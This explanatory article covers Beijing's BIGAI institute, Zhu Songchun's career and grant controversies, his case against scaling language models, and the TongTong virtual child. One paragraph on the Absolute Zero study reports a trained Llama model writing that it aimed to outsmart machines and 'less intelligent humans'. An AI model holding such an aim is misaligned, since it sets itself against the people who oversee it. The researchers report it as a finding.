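# The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Zhu Songchun's AGI program

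## The institute, its founder and its backers

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI, 北京通用人工智能研究院) is a state-backed, non-profit research laboratory in Haidian, Beijing's university district. Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision scientist who publishes in English as Song-Chun Zhu, founded it in 2020 after 28 years in the United States and still directs it. The institute works towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle an open-ended range of tasks as people do. According to *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), it is the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission.

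Most leading AI systems are built on large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Zhu believes that making these models larger will never produce general intelligence, and the institute is instead trying to build agents that learn from little data and act on values of their own.

Zhu's definition of general AI is stricter than the usual one. In *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview for the state-run outlet Economic View (Yuan, 2025), he sets three conditions: the system can complete an unlimited range of tasks, it finds tasks for itself in the scene around it, and values rather than data drive its decisions. The third condition requires a value function, which scores how good a state of the world is for an agent and so determines what the agent will try to bring about. Such an agent could have goals that people do not want it to have. Value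 alignment aims to prevent this by making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human values.

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AGI or merely "general-purpose AI", and the translator of Yuan's interview notes that Chinese writers usually mean the latter. Zhu clearly means AGI. Much of the argument about the institute's importance depends on whether Chinese officials do too.

### From statistical vision to Beijing

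As an undergraduate in Hefei, Zhu read *Vision* by David Marr, a British neuroscientist who described seeing as a form of computation, and came to want a similar theory of intelligence as a whole. The Guardian's *‘I have to do it’* (2025), a profile based on four meetings with Zhu, describes his path from Hefei to Harvard in 1992. His doctoral adviser was David Mumford, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had turned to computer vision.

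Their group treated vision as a problem in statistics. In the texture model that Zhu, Mumford and Ying Nian Wu published in 1998, a computer passes an image of a texture, such as grass, through a set of filters and records how often each filter gives each response. It then looks for the most random probability distribution over images that still reproduces those frequencies. This distribution has the form p(I) = (1/Z) exp(−U(I)), where I is an image, U adds up learned penalties on the filter responses, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Samples from the distribution are new images of grass. Zhu kept this vocabulary in his later theory of agents, where U stands for "potential functions" that describe how the world works and V stands for values.

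Yann LeCun and others were meanwhile teaching neural networks to read handwriting. The two schools used different mathematics, but both replaced hand-written rules with learning from data. Zhu maintains that his school laid the foundation for deep learning and never got the credit. A longtime collaborator disputes this in The Guardian. He agrees that Zhu was an early advocate of learning from data, but credits the team of neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton with the algorithms that made the approach work at scale.

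Zhu joined the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 2002 and won the Marr Prize, the top award in computer vision, in 2003. In 2004 he and a Microsoft executive set up the Lotus Hill Institute in Ezhou, his home town, to label images for training. After its staff had labelled more than half a million images, Zhu stopped believing in the approach because the right label depended on the task. A robot picking up a cup needs the location of the handle, while a person estimating the cup's price needs the brand and the material. He closed Lotus Hill in 2010. His laboratory at UCLA, the Center for Vision, Cognition, Learning and Autonomy, began studying how to infer what an object is for, what holds it up and what the people in a scene want, which a picture implies but doesn't show.

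Two years later, a neural network from Hinton's team won the ImageNet contest, which used the kind of large labelled dataset that Zhu had given up on, and the field moved towards big data. "Just as I turned my back to big data, it exploded," he wrote to Mumford. In 2017 he founded DMAI, a Los Angeles start-up, to develop his cognitive approach commercially.

Zhu says he decided to leave the United States in the summer of 2020. He says he was disaffected with the direction of AI research and with American politics, by which he means both campus progressivism and the national-security campaigns of the first Trump administration. Funding was another reason, because much of his had come from the US military and he found it harder to obtain as relations with China soured. Mark Nitzberg, a friend since Harvard, recalls Zhu telling him that China was offering "resources that I could never get in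 the United States".

The order of events is disputed. Zhu says he had no Chinese job offer when he decided to return to China. By his account, he moved that August and had professorships at Peking and Tsinghua universities by the autumn, and the city then agreed to sponsor an institute. Two people familiar with the matter told The Guardian that he and the municipal government had been discussing a move since early 2018. Zhu denies that he discussed his return in his conversations with officials that year. If the anonymous sources are right, the institute began with the city's effort to recruit Zhu, well before the break with America that he describes.

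### The American grants

Zhu's links with China drew attention while he was still at UCLA. Osawa and Drange reported in *Huawei's Deep Ties to U.S. Researchers Face Backlash* that he had received a third of a $450,000 grant from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and did not want the rest. Zhu says the money came without conditions and paid for his doctoral students' research.

The larger controversy came after Zhu had left. In the Newsweek investigation *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions*, Tatlow (2023) counted at least $30 million in federal grants for research that he led. She wrote that Pentagon funding continued while he founded a second institute near Wuhan, accepted a post at a Beijing university that supports military research, and joined a Chinese "talent plan", a state program for recruiting scientists from abroad. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party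 (2024) and the House Energy and Commerce Committee then opened an inquiry and asked UCLA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense for documents. The committees' Republican leaders highlighted $1.2 million that the Office of Naval Research gave in 2021, the year after Zhu's departure. That money went to a project he had once led, not to his work in Beijing.

In 2025 Zhu denied any affiliation with the Beijing Institute of Technology, but said he had co-supervised one of its doctoral students, who worked at Lotus Hill. As for the talent plan, he said that Lotus Hill had applied in 2009 for a grant from the Ezhou government that subsidised salaries and lapsed when he closed Lotus Hill. In their letter, quoted in The Washington Times (2024), the lawmakers said instead that he joined the national Thousand Talents Plan in 2010. Many local programs borrowed the national plan's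 name, so Zhu and the lawmakers may be describing the same grant.

UCLA did not respond when The Washington Times asked for comment. The National Science Foundation had told Newsweek that it learned of the risks only "near the end range" of Zhu's funding (McKenzie, 2024, *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*). The Department of Defense said that the grants involved many researchers and that international collaboration brings benefits, including the chance to recruit talent from China. William Hannas, the lead analyst at CSET, who does not defend the arrangement, told the magazine that "we don't embargo basic science in any field", which explains much of why the funding could continue for so long.

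### How the institute works

BIGAI's main backer in Beijing is the city. *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General Artificial Intelligence"), the institute's 2026 brochure, credits the municipal party committee and government with guidance and support, and names the national ministries of science and of education as co-sponsors. The institute is a "new-type research and development institution", a body outside the universities, though BIGAI's *About Us* page describes it as affiliated with Peking, Tsinghua and other leading Chinese universities. In practice it is closely tied to Peking and Tsinghua through Zhu, who also heads Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and its school of intelligence science, and holds a chair at Tsinghua.

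According to the brochure, university professors and their graduate students and postdoctoral researchers explore ideas fairly freely. The institute assembles the results into shared platforms and complete systems, such as its virtual child, TongTong. Joint laboratories with large companies then adapt the systems to industrial needs. Zhu calls this an example of the "new national system" (新型举国体制), China's current term for mobilising state bodies, laboratories and firms around one technical goal. He sees his project as too large for any single professor's group, so its success depends partly on this organisation.

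The institute also trains its own future staff. In 2021 Zhu set up undergraduate "Tong classes" at Peking and Tsinghua universities, named after the first character of 通用, "general". The Peking class combines science with the humanities and leads to a degree in artificial intelligence, while the Tsinghua class belongs to the automation department and builds on control theory. A joint doctoral program followed in 2023 with the education ministry's support. Each doctoral student has one supervisor at a university and another at the institute, and either proposes a topic that follows the institute's research plans or joins one of its projects. The program's stated aim is to overcome the bottlenecks of the "big data paradigm". Students who enter it have therefore sided with Zhu in the scientific dispute over that paradigm before they start work, which makes the team more coherent and perhaps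 leaves it with fewer internal critics.

Also in 2023, the science ministry approved a state key laboratory for "cross-media" general AI, meaning systems that combine vision, language, hearing and other channels. The institute runs the laboratory jointly with Peking University, and Zhu directs it. Two municipal key laboratories cover AI safety and embodied systems, which are agents with a physical or simulated body.

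The brochure presents six commercial ventures. The best funded is DMAI (暗物智能), which has raised more than 1 billion yuan. It is older than the institute and now sells computing services and industry models. 德塔智能, which makes control software for humanoid robots, has raised more than 100 million yuan at a pre-investment valuation of 1.5 billion yuan. 通智芯片, a chip company, has raised nearly 100 million yuan for a processor designed for AGI algorithms. The other three work on expressive robot faces, touch sensors and a support platform for one-person businesses. These figures are BIGAI's own, and the brochure was written partly to attract partners.

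Fewer figures are available for the institute itself. CSET reports that it has room for 1,000 staff and that its researchers include about 30 senior scientists with degrees from leading American and British universities. Many of them came from Zhu's team at UCLA. Two people close to Zhu told The Guardian that Chinese sources had offered him several hundred million dollars in research funding over five years. The offer was made to Zhu rather than the institute, so it indicates only the order of magnitude of what the institute might spend.

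### Political standing

In 2023 Zhu joined the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), the country's top political advisory body. There he proposed that China treat AGI as it had once treated "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era program that gave the country nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and its first satellite. The comparison is widely cited, but accounts of it differ. The House committees cite Zhu as equating the AI race with the race for the atomic bomb in *military* importance, whereas CSET writes only of importance. When The Guardian asked Zhu, he talked about organisation, saying that American academics had always wanted a Manhattan Project for AI and that China should have a centralised plan too. The military and organisational meanings are hard to separate because the original program built weapons. The CPPCC does not legislate, so the proposal shows only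 what Zhu wanted from the state.

The central party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, named Zhu a national model worker in 2025, and Beijing's government work report that year mentioned TongTong. One of his former students told The Guardian that officials "really like how he frames things".

The American think tank CSET argued in a 2023 study that Zhu's record, professional network and openness to other methods made the project credible, and it urged the United States and its allies to watch Chinese AI more closely through open sources. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, Johnson (2025) treats the institute as a milestone in national policy. Johnson argues that AGI began to change from a distant prospect into an explicit goal when the city of Beijing backed the institute in 2020,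 and that other provinces and then the central government adopted that goal.

Johnson shows convincingly that the Chinese state wants frontier AI as well as useful applications. His evidence that it wants AGI in Zhu's sense is weaker. He counts provincial competitions in applying "General Artificial Intelligence" as steps towards AGI, though "general-purpose AI" would fit their titles at least as well. He acknowledges that Xi Jinping's 2018 speech on AI did not use the term, and he has to infer a "tacit endorsement" from Xi's April 2025 speech.

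The policies Zhu cites mostly support the technology he argues against. In June 2025 the industry ministry called for a coordinated build-out of general and industry-specific large models, and the State Council asked for foundation models for science in its "AI+" plan that August. Chinese companies are also building large models, and PBS describes those from Moonshot AI and Alibaba as approaching the best American systems. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, now calls AGI a certainty, so pursuing it distinguishes Zhu's institute less than it did in 2020. Zhu himself told Yuan that China's "battle of the hundred models" in 2023 had wasted resources on imitation, which suggests that his view had not become national policy.

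Even the city of Beijing has backed both approaches. The similarly named Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 北京智源人工智能研究院) is a separate non-profit that opened in 2018, also with municipal and science-ministry support. It is best known for Wu Dao, a family of very large models, the second of which was released in 2021 with 1.75 trillion parameters. Most of the city's 2023 measures for general AI that Johnson lists support large models, through pooled computing power, open training data and research on algorithms. The city also promises to explore "new paths" through embodied and brain-inspired systems, which is where Zhu's institute fits.

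## "Small data, big task" and the case against scaling language models

Zhu calls his alternative to large models "small data, big task". In this approach, a single agent should learn to handle an open-ended range of tasks from few examples, using a general understanding of how objects and people behave. The opposite approach, "big data, small task", trains a system to do one narrow job from an enormous number of examples.

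Zhu wants a system to learn causes and purposes from small amounts of data, since these carry over from one task to another, while surface patterns often don't. This differs from few-shot learning, in which a system picks up a new task from a handful of examples. Given three sentences with their translations, a language model will usually translate a fourth, but only because it has already trained on trillions of words, which Zhu counts as data. His approach also differs from training an ordinary system on less data, which would normally just make it worse.

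Zhu says he has advocated this approach since 2010, the year he closed Lotus Hill. In the abstract of his 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, he presents it as a break with the statistical, data-driven tradition he had helped to found. His favourite illustration is a crow. *AI*, the English version of a 2017 essay by Zhu, describes a wild crow that cannot open a nut, notices that passing cars can, and drops its nuts where the traffic will crush them. It then learns to wait for the lights to stop the cars before it collects the pieces. The crow learns all this without being given labelled examples. On BIGAI's website, Zhu compares AGI to this crow and today's language models to a parrot, which repeats phrases without knowing what they are for.

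The comparison leaves out evolution, which equipped the crow long before it saw a car. A defender of language models could say that training on text does for them what millions of years of evolution did for the crow. Zhu would answer that evolution gave the crow a particular kind of mind and a set of drives, and that no number of examples can substitute for them. Much of the dispute over scaling is about whether he is right.

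### The hidden side of a household scene

The fullest early statement of the approach is *Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020). The lead author is Yixin Zhu, then at Song-Chun Zhu's UCLA laboratory, and the 12 authors include Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. The title refers to dark matter, which astronomers cannot see but infer from the movement of what they can see. *Dark, Beyond Deep* argues that people understand a picture in the same way, by inferring five factors that are not visible in the pixels: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility.

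Their example is a single picture of a household scene with a person, a kettle, an upturned ketchup bottle and a dog. Functionality is what a thing is for, so a viewer assumes that the kettle, which is for heating and pouring water, has water in it. The dog seems to hang in mid-air, but physics requires something to hold it up, so the viewer concludes that it is on a glass table, which existing vision software can hardly detect. Intent explains the bottle, which somebody turned over so that gravity would bring the ketchup to the cap. Causality links actions to changes, so the viewer expects that tilting the kettle will fill an empty cup. Utility is what a person values. If people mostly choose the easiest way to get what they want, their choices reveal their preferences, and someone who boils water with cold juice in reach probably wants a hot drink.

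An agent that understands pouring should need few examples of any new kettle, because pouring works the same way whatever the kettle's shape. The paper describes a test of this kind of transfer, devised by Mark Edmonds and colleagues, in which a player must find every way of opening a door by pushing levers. The player then enters a room that looks different but obeys the same hidden causal rule. A player who has learned the rule should do better in the new room than one who has memorised lever positions and has to start again.

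Zhu and colleagues support their case with separate models of different abilities, so the paper outlines a research program but doesn't demonstrate that one system can do all this. It predates ChatGPT by more than two years, and its target was image classifiers, which used masses of labelled pictures to do one job. Zhu later presented the same shift as the way to human-level general intelligence, in a keynote for MICCAI's *Big Task Small Data, 1001-AI* (2023), a workshop on medical imaging.

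He now applies "big data, small task" to language models too, according to a profile on the Vietnamese news site VnExpress. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET report by Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), explains that the "small task" here is predicting the next word. This changes the phrase's meaning. An image classifier's task is small both in training and in use, but a language model trained to predict the next word can then translate, write software and do mathematics, so the label fits only its training.

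### The argument against scaling

Zhu's case against language models as a route to AGI runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models capture correlations in text.
2. General intelligence needs an understanding of causes, a body through which to perceive and act, and goals that the agent sets for itself.
3. More data and more computing power cannot supply these.
4. Making language models larger will therefore not produce AGI.

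He restated all of it in July 2026, when he spoke at the World AI Conference as BIGAI's director. He said a language model is in essence a tool for statistical pattern matching, with no real understanding, reasoning or grasp of cause and effect. He gave further reasons in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* ("Don't let 'Musk faith' lead China's AI industry astray"), an interview with 晓静 (2026) for Tencent's technology news service. He argued that an animal's cognitive architecture limits what it can learn, and that extra training will not take it past that limit. He compared scaling to a student who gets many exam papers in advance but never builds up knowledge or habits of thought. In a 2025 book he called the language model a "brain in a vat", which can talk but has no link from its words to the world.

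Zhu told 晓静 that language models work as tools for conversation, writing and help with programming, but that whether a tool has value is a separate question from whether it leads to AGI. He had earlier compared Chinese developers of large models to people climbing Everest to reach the moon, who will need a different vehicle however high they climb.

### Who else has doubts

Zhu's position has some support in China, though less than it first appears. Hannas and colleagues collected statements by leading Chinese scientists and found widespread scepticism that language models could reach general AI by themselves. But Tang Jie, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Yaqin all still see language models as part of the answer. Tang, who founded the model developer Zhipu, thinks AI must be embodied to reach human level, yet he also says that scaling "still has a long way to go". Huang, a former head of BAAI, expects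 scaling to keep working and wants to add bodies and brain-inspired designs. Zhang, of Tsinghua, complains that language models waste computing power and do not truly understand the physical world, and he proposes combining them with explicit physical principles.

Zhu's harder line has fewer supporters. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive who chairs the academic committee of Zhu's institute at Peking University, agrees the current route will not lead to real intelligence. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, believes only a system that mirrors the structure of the brain will achieve it, and builds networks whose units fire in timed pulses as neurons do.

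The CSET team also searched for Chinese research papers on general AI and language models, and one of its experts picked out 24 that address the models' weaknesses. Zhu is an author of six of them. Many of the others try to improve language models rather than replace them. The selection shows that Chinese researchers take the weaknesses seriously, but not how many think the approach is a dead end.

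### The argument after the results of 2026

Hannas and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that there was no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge from next-word prediction. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The result contradicts the view that language models only match patterns, because Claude had no existing proof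 to repeat and had to reason in the sense that matters to a mathematician.

One reason is that the leading models no longer learn only by predicting text. Developers also give them problems and reward them for correct answers, so "correlations in text" describes the first stage of their training better than it describes the finished system.

Zhu can reply that proving a theorem doesn't show causal understanding, because theorems follow from axioms and number theory doesn't cover physical cause and effect. He can also point out that people chose the problem and that Alpöge guided the approach for most of the work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Both points are fair, but they support a narrower claim than the one Zhu made in July, when he said that language models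 lack real reasoning as well as causal understanding.

He also told 晓静 that agents built on these models still had to solve long-range planning, accuracy and self-checking before they could do real work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) measures something close to this. It estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so Zhu's complaint about reliability still has some force, though considerably less than in March.

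These results do not refute Zhu's demand that AI have a body and set its own goals, since OpenAI's researchers gave the agents their tasks. Physical common sense also remains an unsolved problem, and scientists who build large models agree. Wang Zhongyuan, the present head of BAAI, argued in June that AI must move from predicting the next word to predicting the next physical state, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026). The newspaper describes this work on "world models" as still at an early stage. Wang agrees with Zhu about the problem but not the solution, since he would keep prediction and change what the model predicts.

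How much the surviving demands matter depends on the definition of AGI. Under Zhu's criteria, an agent must set its own tasks and act on its own values, so a system that proves every open conjecture on request would still not qualify. No result in mathematics or programming could refute this part of the argument, but that also makes it less informative. A government that wants to know whether language models will transform science or the economy learns little from the fact that they do not meet Zhu's definition. The more interesting claim is that unlimited competence requires self-set goals, which Zhu has yet to show.

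In January 2025 Zhu complained to Yuan that people wrongly saw computing power as all that mattered and neglected algorithms and data quality. He was largely right about this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years has come from progress in algorithms. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training, and some of those advanced the frontier.

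But the better algorithms improved large models rather than replacing them with the cognitive architecture that Zhu has in mind, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It may well be true that scaling alone will not reach AGI, but few of the companies Zhu criticises rely on scaling alone. The claim that language models will not reach AGI, however much their developers improve them, is much stronger, and the evidence of 2026 is more against it than for it. Zhu's best remaining point is that a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model. No result described here has closed that gap. The gap shows that it is possible to learn from far less data, but not that there is a limit to what language models can learn from more.

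### The race as an American story

Zhu also has an explanation for why so many people believe in scaling. At the Peking University forum in January 2025, he told Yuan that the United States controls the "narrative" of AI. He said this narrative presents data, computing power and chips as barriers that nobody else can cross, which discourages other countries and draws the world's capital to American companies. By July 2026 he had developed this into a theory of a "trio" of Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington, in which the race to AGI gives companies funding, investors a growth story and politicians a strategic contest with China. He expects the bubble to burst, but thinks America will keep the data centres, power grids and scientists that the money paid for, much as it kept the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s.

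In the speech he says marketing has helped spread three ideas: that large models are AGI, that scale will bring AGI about, and that AI could wipe out humanity. He singles out Anthropic for advertising the danger of its Mythos 5 model while preparing to sell shares. He adds that AI safety matters and that he objects to the exaggeration. With 晓静 he extends the complaint to investors' "Musk faith", the habit of rewarding grand promises however late they are fulfilled.

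Companies that need huge sums do have reasons to promise a great deal, and Zhu's definition of a bubble, as investors paying too much and too early for a technology's future value, is sensible. But none of this shows whether the technology works. His comparison with the 1990s weakens his case, because the internet transformed the economy after its bubble burst. It is also awkward that Zhu's speech cites Washington's June 2026 order cutting off foreign users from Anthropic's strongest models as proof that frontier AI has become a strategic resource, while dismissing the company's warnings about the same models as salesmanship.

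Zhu also has a stake in the argument, because he leads a state-backed program that competes with large models for money and talent. In the speech he calls for a "Chinese narrative" of AGI to counter the American one. That narrative is not always consistent with his science. In the interview with Yuan, he recommends "small data, big tasks" but also lists China's massive data resources among its advantages for training models.

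### Absolute Zero

BIGAI itself works with language models, and one such project is a useful test of the small-data thesis. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to improve its reasoning without problems or answers from people. Seven of the 11 authors were at Tsinghua University, two at BIGAI and two at Pennsylvania State University. Zilong Zheng of BIGAI was one of the two corresponding authors.

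The model both sets problems and solves them. Each problem has a short computer program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might double a number and add one, turning an input of 3 into an output of 7. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce the output, or write the program after seeing several pairs of inputs and outputs. An ordinary Python interpreter, the software that runs such programs, rejects any that crash, use risky functions or give different results on two runs. It also marks the solutions.

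The model earns rewards as solver for correct answers and as setter for problems of useful difficulty. If the solver succeeds on a share *s* of its attempts, the setter receives 1 − *s*, or nothing if every attempt fails. A problem solved one time in four earns the setter 0.75, and one solved every time earns nothing. The process began from one program that returns its input.

The authors then tested the models on standard problems in programming and mathematics that had played no part in the training. The average scores, out of 100, were:

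| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter version beat the best comparable model by 1.8 points, although that model had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points after practice on only code.

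This result is weaker evidence for small data than it first appears, because Qwen2.5-Coder is a language model that Alibaba had already pretrained on a vast amount of text and code. "Zero data" means that no further data was added. The method also helped most when the starting model was larger and more capable, as an advocate of scaling would predict.

The system finds its own tasks, which is the part of the method closest to Zhu's thinking. Zhao and colleagues tested how much this mattered by letting a model set problems without rewarding it for setting good ones. The average score fell by only 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. The model clearly benefited from writing its own problems, but learning to choose good ones added little. The researchers had also fixed the kinds of problem and the rewards, so the model was not choosing its goals in the sense that Zhu requires. Its answers were checked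 by a Python interpreter, which is infallible, and a household robot has no equivalent.

The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the thesis, that self-generated practice can replace much of the human teaching once a model has learned from big data. It provides no evidence that an agent can do without the big data.

The training also had an unexpected result. The Llama version's written reasoning included the aim "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which the researchers called the "uh-oh moment". They reported several worrying passages from the same model but did not establish what caused them, so the remark is weak evidence of any settled aim. They concluded that a system that sets its own problems still needs human oversight.

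## TongTong and the Tong Test

TongTong (通通), also called "Little Girl", is a virtual child in a simulated home and BIGAI's best-known attempt to build an agent with goals of its own. The institute first showed her to the public in January 2024. Her design follows Zhu's CUV framework, and the institute measures her progress with the Tong Test, which it designed.

### The CUV framework

*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), with Zhu as last author, states the framework mathematically. It describes every agent as a point in a space with three parts: the agent's cognitive architecture (C), potential functions (U) and value functions (V).

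U contains the agent's skills. Each skill takes in a scene and returns a result, such as the names of the objects in a kitchen, and training adjusts the skill's parameters to make it more accurate. V represents what the agent cares about, with one dimension for each need, such as health or wealth. Agents differ in how much weight they give each need.

C connects the two. It first selects the value to pursue now and the skills that might help. Those skills turn the scene into a parse graph, a network of people and objects linked by relations such as "the pot is on the stove". C then generates a second graph of a future scene in which the chosen value would be higher. The agent's task is the path from the first graph to the second, and C chooses actions to complete it.

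In this scheme, values drive learning because they produce tasks, and tasks require skills. An agent that comes to value other people's good opinion will face tasks that involve guessing what they want, and will have to learn how. New skills and experience then lead to new values. He and his colleagues call an agent that reaches human level in all three parts a "Tong Agent". They leave open where such growth would end, and compare this question to the halting problem in computing, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

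Most existing methods fit within the framework. An image classifier, for example, is a skill in U, and reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, belongs in C. This makes the framework a convenient common vocabulary, but if nearly every learning system fits, the framework alone cannot show which will become generally intelligent, and the evidence has to come from a working agent.

In Chinese, Zhu calls V 心, the heart or mind, and U 理, principle. According to BIGAI's brochure, 心 stands for an agent's subjective values and 理 for the states and laws of the physical world and society, and 心 should drive 理. The institute's slogan, 为机器立心, comes from this idea and roughly means "giving machines a heart". In BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025), Zhu links his approach to the school of Wang Yangming, a Ming-dynasty philosopher who held that the mind shapes the reality we perceive. But Wang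 taught that principle is not separate from the mind, so the division into two systems is Zhu's own. The terms connect the program to Chinese philosophy but don't affect the mathematics.

### A crooked picture frame

BIGAI unveiled TongTong at an exhibition in Beijing on January 28 and 29, 2024, according to an account republished by the International Astronautical Federation. As the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* reported, "when programmed to like things tidy" she would straighten a crooked picture frame without an instruction, and fetch a stool if the frame was too high. In the terms of the framework, the steps are:

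1. Tidiness has a high weight in V, so C selects it as the value to pursue.
2. Visual skills in U identify the frame and its tilt, which go into the graph of the current scene.
3. C generates a target scene in which the frame is level. TongTong now has a task that nobody gave her.
4. Causal knowledge limits the ways to complete it. She has to touch the frame to turn it, it is above her reach, and standing on a stool would raise her reach. Getting the stool becomes a subtask.
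5. She acts: she fetches the stool, climbs it and straightens the frame. The scene matches the target, and its value to her has risen.

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) calls this sequence the "value-causality-behavior chain" and illustrates it with a monkey whose hunger gives it the goal of getting a banana. Gravity prevents the monkey from jumping two metres, so it climbs the tree.

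AI researchers have used a very similar puzzle since the 1960s, in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb onto it. Planning programs solve it easily when given the goal, the objects and the effects of each action. The use of the stool is therefore less novel and less interesting than the third step, in which the agent generates the goal. However, the developers had supplied the value behind that goal, and getting from "tidy is good" to "level the frame" takes little inference. Tests in unfamiliar houses where several of her values conflict would provide stronger evidence, if they counted how often she chose sensibly. The reports describe successes and give no failure rate.

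### The software underneath

According to Yan's (2024) China Daily article, *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure*, BIGAI trained TongTong with two of its own systems, TongOS 2.0 and TongPL 2.0. The brochure describes TongOS as an operating system for agents that manages intentions, values and tasks as well as computing resources. TongPL is a programming language for building agents, meant to let those agents find tasks and break them into parts. TongTong combines neural networks, probabilistic inference and symbolic logic in a single loop of learning and reasoning.

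These descriptions omit TongTong's source code, the size of her networks and their training data. They also leave unclear whether one of the networks is a language model. TongTong holds conversations, so some component must process language, and a language model would fit into U as one skill among many. Zhu accepts language models as tools, so using one would not contradict his position, but it would make TongTong weaker evidence for learning from small data.

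*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related project, ValuePlanner, a household agent that decides for itself what to do. It was built by researchers from BIGAI, Peking University and Tsinghua, who do not present it as TongTong's software. The agent has seven values, such as achievement and stewardship (care for the home), each with a fixed weight, and these weights make up its personality. The total value of a course of action is the sum of the gains in each value at every step, each multiplied by that value's weight. Suppose stewardship has a weight of 0.8 and pleasure 0.2. Wiping a table that raises stewardship by 5 is worth 4, and watching television that raises pleasure by 5 is worth 1, so the agent cleans first. Repeating the same action brings smaller and smaller gains, which keeps the agent from endlessly wiping a clean table.

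A language model proposes subgoals, such as a full cup, and then evaluates them critically. A conventional planning program searches for actions that achieve each subgoal. If it finds none, the language model diagnoses the failure and tries again. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent balanced competing values over long periods in ways that agents driven by instructions or simple needs did not.

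The language model weighs the values and decides what to do, while the planner supplies the knowledge of cause and effect. People still choose the weight of each value, and the agent receives a complete symbolic description of the house, so it never has to recognise a crooked frame by sight. Even so, ValuePlanner suggests that a language model can provide much of the self-direction that Zhu finds missing, if it is combined with other software.

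### Version 3.0 and Tong Brain

BIGAI released TongTong 3.0 on March 29, 2026, at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference in Beijing. The institute claims breakthroughs in cognitive, social and spatial intelligence, according to *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* ("Version 3.0 of TongTong, the world's first general agent, makes its debut"), a report in Science and Technology Daily (He, 2026). Zhu's team says TongTong now expresses consistent values over a long conversation and steers it according to her own personality. She trains in an "AI town" with more than a hundred detailed interiors and an outdoor city, and can also learn by searching the web, reading books and watching videos.

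Wu Yu, an engineer at the institute, said that TongTong shows her whole chain of reasoning, which makes her decisions traceable and avoids the "hallucinations", or confident falsehoods, of large models. Visible reasoning helps people find mistakes but doesn't prevent them, since a system can reason openly from a false belief. The report gives no error rates. TongTong learns from books and videos, so it is unclear how small her "small data" now is, and BIGAI has given no figure.

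The same forum named Tong Brain (通脑), BIGAI's engine for physical robots, one of its major achievements. The engine has a decision centre, which perceives, remembers and reasons, and a control system for movement. It is supposed to let robots make the same value-driven decisions in real rooms, where objects slip and sensors fail. The brochure describes this aim but gives no success rates for robots that use the complete engine.

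### How the Tong Test works

Peng and colleagues, again including Zhu, proposed the Tong Test because they found older tests unsuited to AGI. A machine passes the Turing test if a person conversing with it in text cannot tell that it is a machine. That test gives only a pass or a fail, depends on how knowledgeable the judge is, and covers only language. When a test uses a fixed set of problems, developers can tune their systems to it. The Tong Test instead puts an agent in a simulated world and generates new scenes each time.

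It defines a task as a pair of sets of states, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each set has the form φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i}, which means all the states s of the world in which certain measured features f_i have required values t_i. For the picture frame, let f₁ be its tilt in degrees and f₂ the height of its centre in centimetres:

- φ_initial = {s | f₁(s) = 12, f₂(s) = 160}
- φ_target = {s | f₁(s) = 0, f₂(s) = 160}

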